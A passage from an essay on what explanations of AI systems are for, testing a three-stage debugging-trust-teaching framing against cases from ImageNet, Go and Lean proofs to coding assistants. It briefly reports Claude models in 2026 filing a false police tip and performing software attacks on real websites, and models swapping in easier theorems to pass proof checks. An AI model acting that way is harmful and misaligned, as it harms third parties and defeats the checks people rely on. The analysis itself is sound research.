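It is also unclear whether either model was involved in work on the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge did not specify a version. It is safer to conclude that, across the Claude family in the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had good grounds to trust a proof from one model and hoped to learn from it, while investigators were still debugging the conduct of others. Under the three-stage framing, debugging should have ended before teaching began.

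Comparing the models' abilities with those of humans would not have revealed these faults, because such a comparison measures whether a system can do something, such as find a weakness in software or write code that exploits it. On such a test, a more effective attack would have earned Mythos 5 a higher score. For Haiku 4.5, there was hardly any ability to compare, since anyone who can fill in a web form can send the police a false tip. In both cases, the fault was in what the model did with its abilities, and greater ability would only have increased the harm it could do.

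Much of a model's skill at mathematics also comes from working around obstacles. In Lean, this is fairly safe. If a model replaces a hard theorem with an easier one, a comparison tool can detect the switch, and if it skips a step, the kernel rejects the proof. A police website has no equivalent definition of acceptable behaviour, and no similar program checks each action before a model takes it. Dozens of people had compiled and checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day. The false tip, which the site had marked as spam, took two months to detect and report, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable".

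## Choosing what an explanation is for: the cases compared

Like the Claude models of 2026, the earlier cases are hard to sort into three stages.

| Task | People in the comparison | Ahead on average | Ahead on the system's weakest inputs | Purposes that applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | Online workers | People until 2021, then AI | People, for example at reading clocks | Debugging |
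| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Two annotators, later five trained labellers | Depends on the person and the marking | People, for example on small objects | Debugging, trust |
| Naming birds | Untrained people | AI | Not tested | Debugging, teaching |
| Go | Professionals and amateurs | AI | People who know the ring attack | Debugging, trust, teaching |
| Chess puzzles from AlphaZero | Four grandmasters | AI | Not tested | Teaching |
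| A patient's sex from a retinal photograph | Ophthalmologists and lay people | AI | Not tested | Teaching |
| Skin lesions | Doctors, mostly dermatologists | AI, on a standard test | Unclear, but AI did much worse on patients' own photographs | Trust, teaching |
| COVID-19 in chest X-rays | None | Not tested | Probably radiologists | Debugging |
| Exams, puzzles and long tasks for language models | Groups from average people to specialists | AI in science, probably specialists on puzzles | People, on some easy questions | No explanations tested |
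| Consulting work in 2023 | 758 consultants | Not tested on most tasks | People, on the brand case | Trust |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians | AI | A proof checker rejects failed proofs | Trust, teaching |
| Claude models' conduct on real websites | None | Not a matter of ability | Not a matter of ability | Debugging |

The column on weakest inputs favours people by design. A matching column for people's weakest inputs would often have AI ahead.

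No case in the table supports the assumption that a system is at one level on everything it does. Chess comes closest to supporting it, but the experiment with grandmasters did not test for AlphaZero's weaknesses. A single scale works best for ranking AI models against each other, and those rankings do not include people.

Go is the clearest case in which average performance does not indicate worst-case performance. Go programs played at a superhuman level for years with an undetected fault that an amateur can exploit. Mathematics is different, because a proof checker rejects failed attempts before they can mislead anyone. A good check can therefore provide the reliability that is expected to come with ability in the three-stage framing.

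The choice of human baseline matters less when nobody has the skill yet. On ImageNet, the same network did worse than one annotator and better than another, so treating humans as one group caused problems. This was not a problem with retinal photographs, where ophthalmologists and lay people started at the same level and learned equally well.

The last assumption, that ability relative to humans determines the purpose of an explanation, is partly right. In every experiment on teaching, the machine was better than its students at what it taught them. But debugging was useful both for systems much worse than people and for systems much better than them. Researchers chose these cases for their own reasons, so the table cannot show how often each purpose arises.

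### The best defence of the framing

Selvaraju and colleagues wrote "broadly speaking", and they wanted to help researchers focus on the most fruitful directions, so their passage is most fairly read as a rule of thumb about where effort is most useful. Read that way, there is a good argument for the middle stage.

Suppose a person is right with probability $p$ and a system with probability $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would go wrong only when both did. Compared with always following the better of the two, the gain would be

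$$1 - (1-p)(1-a) - \max(p, a) = \min(p, a)\,\bigl(1 - \max(p, a)\bigr)$$

If the person is right 70 percent of the time, the possible gain from appropriate trust is 9 percentage points with a system that is right 30 percent of the time, 21 points with one that is right 70 percent, and 0.7 points with one that is right 99 percent. For any given person, the possible gain is largest when the system is exactly as accurate as they are, as the framing implies.

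But this does not show that explanations can produce the gain. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where people and AI were about equally accurate, explanations added nothing. The formula also leaves out the harm of trusting a system too much, which is greater when the system is weak. A user who always trusted the 30 percent system would lose 40 points.

The rule of thumb is less convincing for debugging, because people use strong systems more. Suppose a weak system answers 1,000 questions a day and gets 40 percent wrong, while a strong one answers a million and gets 5 percent wrong. A repair that removes a tenth of the mistakes would prevent 40 a day in the weak system and 5,000 in the strong one.

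Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) partly support the framing in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, where they expect people to need fewer explanations as their trust in a system grows. They also give reasons for explanation that greater ability doesn't remove: people may want to contest a decision, a system's estimate of what they want is never quite right, and systems that learn from raw data can fail in ways nobody expected.

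### Applying the framing one domain at a time

A natural fix is to assign a stage to each domain separately. Explanations would then be used for debugging in one field and for teaching in another, and it would not matter that AI as a whole has no single level.

This works when people know where a system's ability changes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers override it there and rely on it elsewhere.

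Medical imaging is harder to divide up. Even within chest X-rays, how networks compared with doctors depended on the condition being looked for. Treating each diagnosis as its own domain helps but isn't enough, because the skin cancer network did much worse on patients' own photographs than on the standard test. Each kind of photograph would need its own stage as well.

In Go, the domain would have to be something like "positions with a large ring of stones". Nobody could have defined that domain before researchers trained a program to find the fault. Developers can use the repaired framing to record what debugging has found, but not to decide when to stop looking.

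Making the domains smaller and smaller doesn't solve the problem either. Eventually each domain is a single input, and knowing whether the system is better than a person on that input is nearly the same as knowing whether its answer is right. A user who knew that would not need an explanation to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Choosing by audience

Another approach starts with the people involved. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, describe six roles, which a loan application illustrates.

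| Role | Who has it in a loan application | What they may want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The developers of the software | How to improve it |
| Operator | The employee who enters the applicant's details | Whether the input is right, and what to pass on |
| Executor | The senior staff who set the lending rules | Whether the decisions are good |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the lender refused, and what would change the result |
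| Data-subject | Earlier customers whose records trained the system | How the system uses their data |
| Examiner | The financial regulator | Whether the system follows the rules |

None of this depends on whether the software predicts defaults better than a bank officer. Looking at the roles also reveals conflicts that ranking the software against humans would hide. The applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants will use this knowledge to game the system.

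The main objection is that a role is a poor guide to what someone needs. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a doctor and a patient can both count as "consumers" of a diagnosis, although they know very different things. A patient or an activist may also be the first to notice a mistake, so debugging isn't only for developers. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge separately from their aims. Three of their seven aims, improving a model, acting on its output and learning about a subject, correspond closely to debugging, trust and teaching. The other four are complying with rules, justifying a decision, contesting one, and finding out how a system uses personal data.

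They link these aims to phases in a system's life, such as development and everyday use, and expect people to return to earlier phases. This keeps the three-stage framing's sensible idea that needs change over time, without tying the changes to human ability. They mention one person who wanted to use a model that predicts surgeons' performance to find out what makes a good surgeon. Learning from a model in this way does not require it to be better than people at surgery.

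Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, reduce the choice to a question for the explanation's recipient: "What will I do with the explanation?" Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn this into a standard for research, asking researchers to name an audience and a decision that an explanation would change, and to compare the result with simpler methods. The work on the doctor and nurse classifier would meet only part of this standard, since it included no comparison without heat maps.

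Orgad and colleagues also list learning from superhuman models as a use, with the chess grandmasters as the example, but they treat it as one use among many, not as a final stage. A drawback of their standard is that researchers often can't predict which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't require all research to lead to action immediately.

Language models now make it easy to write a different explanation for every reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that does this, and warns that these tailored explanations can be persuasive without being faithful to the evidence about the model.

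### Choosing by the source of the right answer

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) distinguish tasks by where their correct answers come from. When people supply the answers, as with labels for photographs, a model is emulating human judgement, and explanations mainly help developers debug it. When the answers come from events, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail, a model may discover patterns that people have missed, and explanations can then teach people those patterns.

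Their own example is detecting fake hotel reviews. They used 800 real reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by online workers who had only imagined a stay. The word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, because people who have not been to a hotel tend to name the city instead of particular places. Few readers would guess this from seeing the word highlighted.

After a short tutorial on such patterns, people were correct about 60 percent of the time and the models more than 85 percent. With highlights or other help during the task, people got above 70 percent. BERT, a neural language model, was correct 90.9 percent of the time and a much simpler model 86.3 percent, but people did better with tutorials and explanations from the simpler model.

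This distinction explains several of the earlier cases. Medical records state a patient's sex, so a network can find signs of it in the retina that no doctor knows. But in the study of severe lung failure, a panel of physicians provided the answers, so the test could not reveal such a discovery.

The bird case is a problem for this distinction, because people supplied the species labels and other people still learned from the networks. Lai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that emulating experts can lead to discoveries for novices, and they treat emulation and discovery as the ends of a continuum. The source of the answers therefore shows whether a model could contain knowledge that no human has, but not whether a particular person could learn from it.

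*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on fake reviews and one on judging whether a text is positive. In the fake-review experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The value of explanations differed a lot between the two tasks. These results are more encouraging than earlier accounts of the same research, but some of the improvement could still come from people trusting an accurate model more.

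### Choosing by whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets someone check the system's answer. Suppose a program reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the program draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

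The same drawing would be much less useful if the question were which of three exits is nearest. The person could confirm that one path works, but would not know whether another exit was closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. So whether an explanation lets people check an answer depends on the question as well as the kind of explanation.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with AI did better than people or AI alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three people did equally well without explanations. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the results were already available, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

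Checking also makes it possible to benefit from very weak AI. In one of their examples, a person classifies pictures into 1,000 categories with 80 percent accuracy, and the AI is right only 10 percent of the time. If the person can recognise the AI's correct answers, they can accept those and do the rest alone:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

The gain is small, but the AI is far below the level at which trust comes up in the three-stage framing. Proof checking is at the opposite extreme, where the system is very strong and its answers are also the easiest to verify.

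Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases. Someone debugging a system needs to know what led to its answer, even if knowing this doesn't help them check the answer. Many decisions also can't be checked when they are made. For example, no explanation can confirm today whether a borrower will repay a loan in five years. And people may not check even when they can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the sources behind AI answers during their tasks.

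More capable models may not make checking easier. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's written justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the reader could judge it correctly without the justification. The score is the average share of correct judgements across the four groups. A reader who accepts every answer scores 1 on each of the two groups of right answers and 0 on each of the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 0.5.

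Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Most of the readers were other AI models, but Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9 percent with them. If the pattern across models holds for newer ones, appropriate trust could become harder to achieve as AI improves.

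When people cannot check an answer, showing them arguments for and against it may help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people with a high-school education difficult science and mathematics problems along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the shares of right and wrong answers that they accepted.

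| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues describe the reasoning text as persuasive but not informative. That seems too harsh, because the text raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 60.4 percent, the same as with arguments on both sides. The groups were also small enough that differences of a few points could be due to chance.

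### One coding assistant, three explanations

AI is now extremely good at some kinds of programming. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at a world final in Tokyo in July 2026, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that another system scored 535.4 at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human scored 498.27.

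Coding agents are much less reliable at following instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked agents' work on public software projects against 2,053 instructions that people had written for them. Average compliance was 59.8 percent, and agents followed most instructions either every time or not at all. The study did not include the competition systems, so the example below combines strengths and weaknesses found in different systems.

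Suppose a delivery company asks a coding assistant for a program that plans short routes for 500 parcels and leaves out cancelled orders. The assistant writes an excellent routing algorithm but removes cancelled orders only from the printed list, so drivers still go to those addresses.

Under the three-stage framing, an explanation of the algorithm is for teaching, and an explanation of the misread instruction is for debugging. Even when applied one domain at a time, the framing doesn't help the company, which has to decide whether to use the program tomorrow morning.

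Sorting the cases by what determines the right answer divides them in a similar way, but for a better reason. The company decides what its instruction means, so the assistant can at best match human judgement about that. The length of a route is a fact about the roads, so the assistant may find a method that no programmer at the company knows.

The two parts also have to be checked differently. Anyone can enter a cancelled order and see whether it appears on a driver's route. If it does, the program is wrong, though passing one test would not prove that it is right. The company can add up the length of a route, but that won't show whether a shorter one exists. It would help if the assistant proved that no route could be shorter than, say, 90 kilometres. Then, if the program's route is 92 kilometres, a better one could save at most 2.

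| Who needs the explanation | For the algorithm | For the misread instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's developer | The kinds of map on which it is slow or wrong | What changes when the same request is worded differently |
| The company | The route's length and a proven lower limit | What the program does with cancelled orders, and a test |
| A learner | Worked steps on a small map | How the wording allowed two different programs |

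The developer needs to find the cause. The all-or-nothing pattern of compliance suggests looking for types of instruction that agents never follow rather than for occasional lapses. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle constraints, cites earlier evidence that strong models can ignore explicit instructions that go against habits from their training. The developer could test whether this is the cause by changing one phrase at a time and rerunning the assistant.

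The company does not need to know any of that. Anyone who read a plain statement that the program removes cancelled orders "from the printed list only" would see the mistake, but many people would not read it. An automatic test that stops the program when a cancelled address appears on a route would be safer.

A learner needs to understand the code as well as have it work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) suggests that novices may benefit from step-by-step explanations, while experts may prefer short summaries. Kim and colleagues recommend teaching people things slightly beyond what they can do alone, which here might mean teaching with a map of five stops before one of 500.

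On Monday a programmer at the company might need the program to work, and on Tuesday the same programmer might want to understand the algorithm. The programmer's job and the assistant's ability would be the same on both days, so the assistant would have to find out what the programmer planned to do with the explanation.
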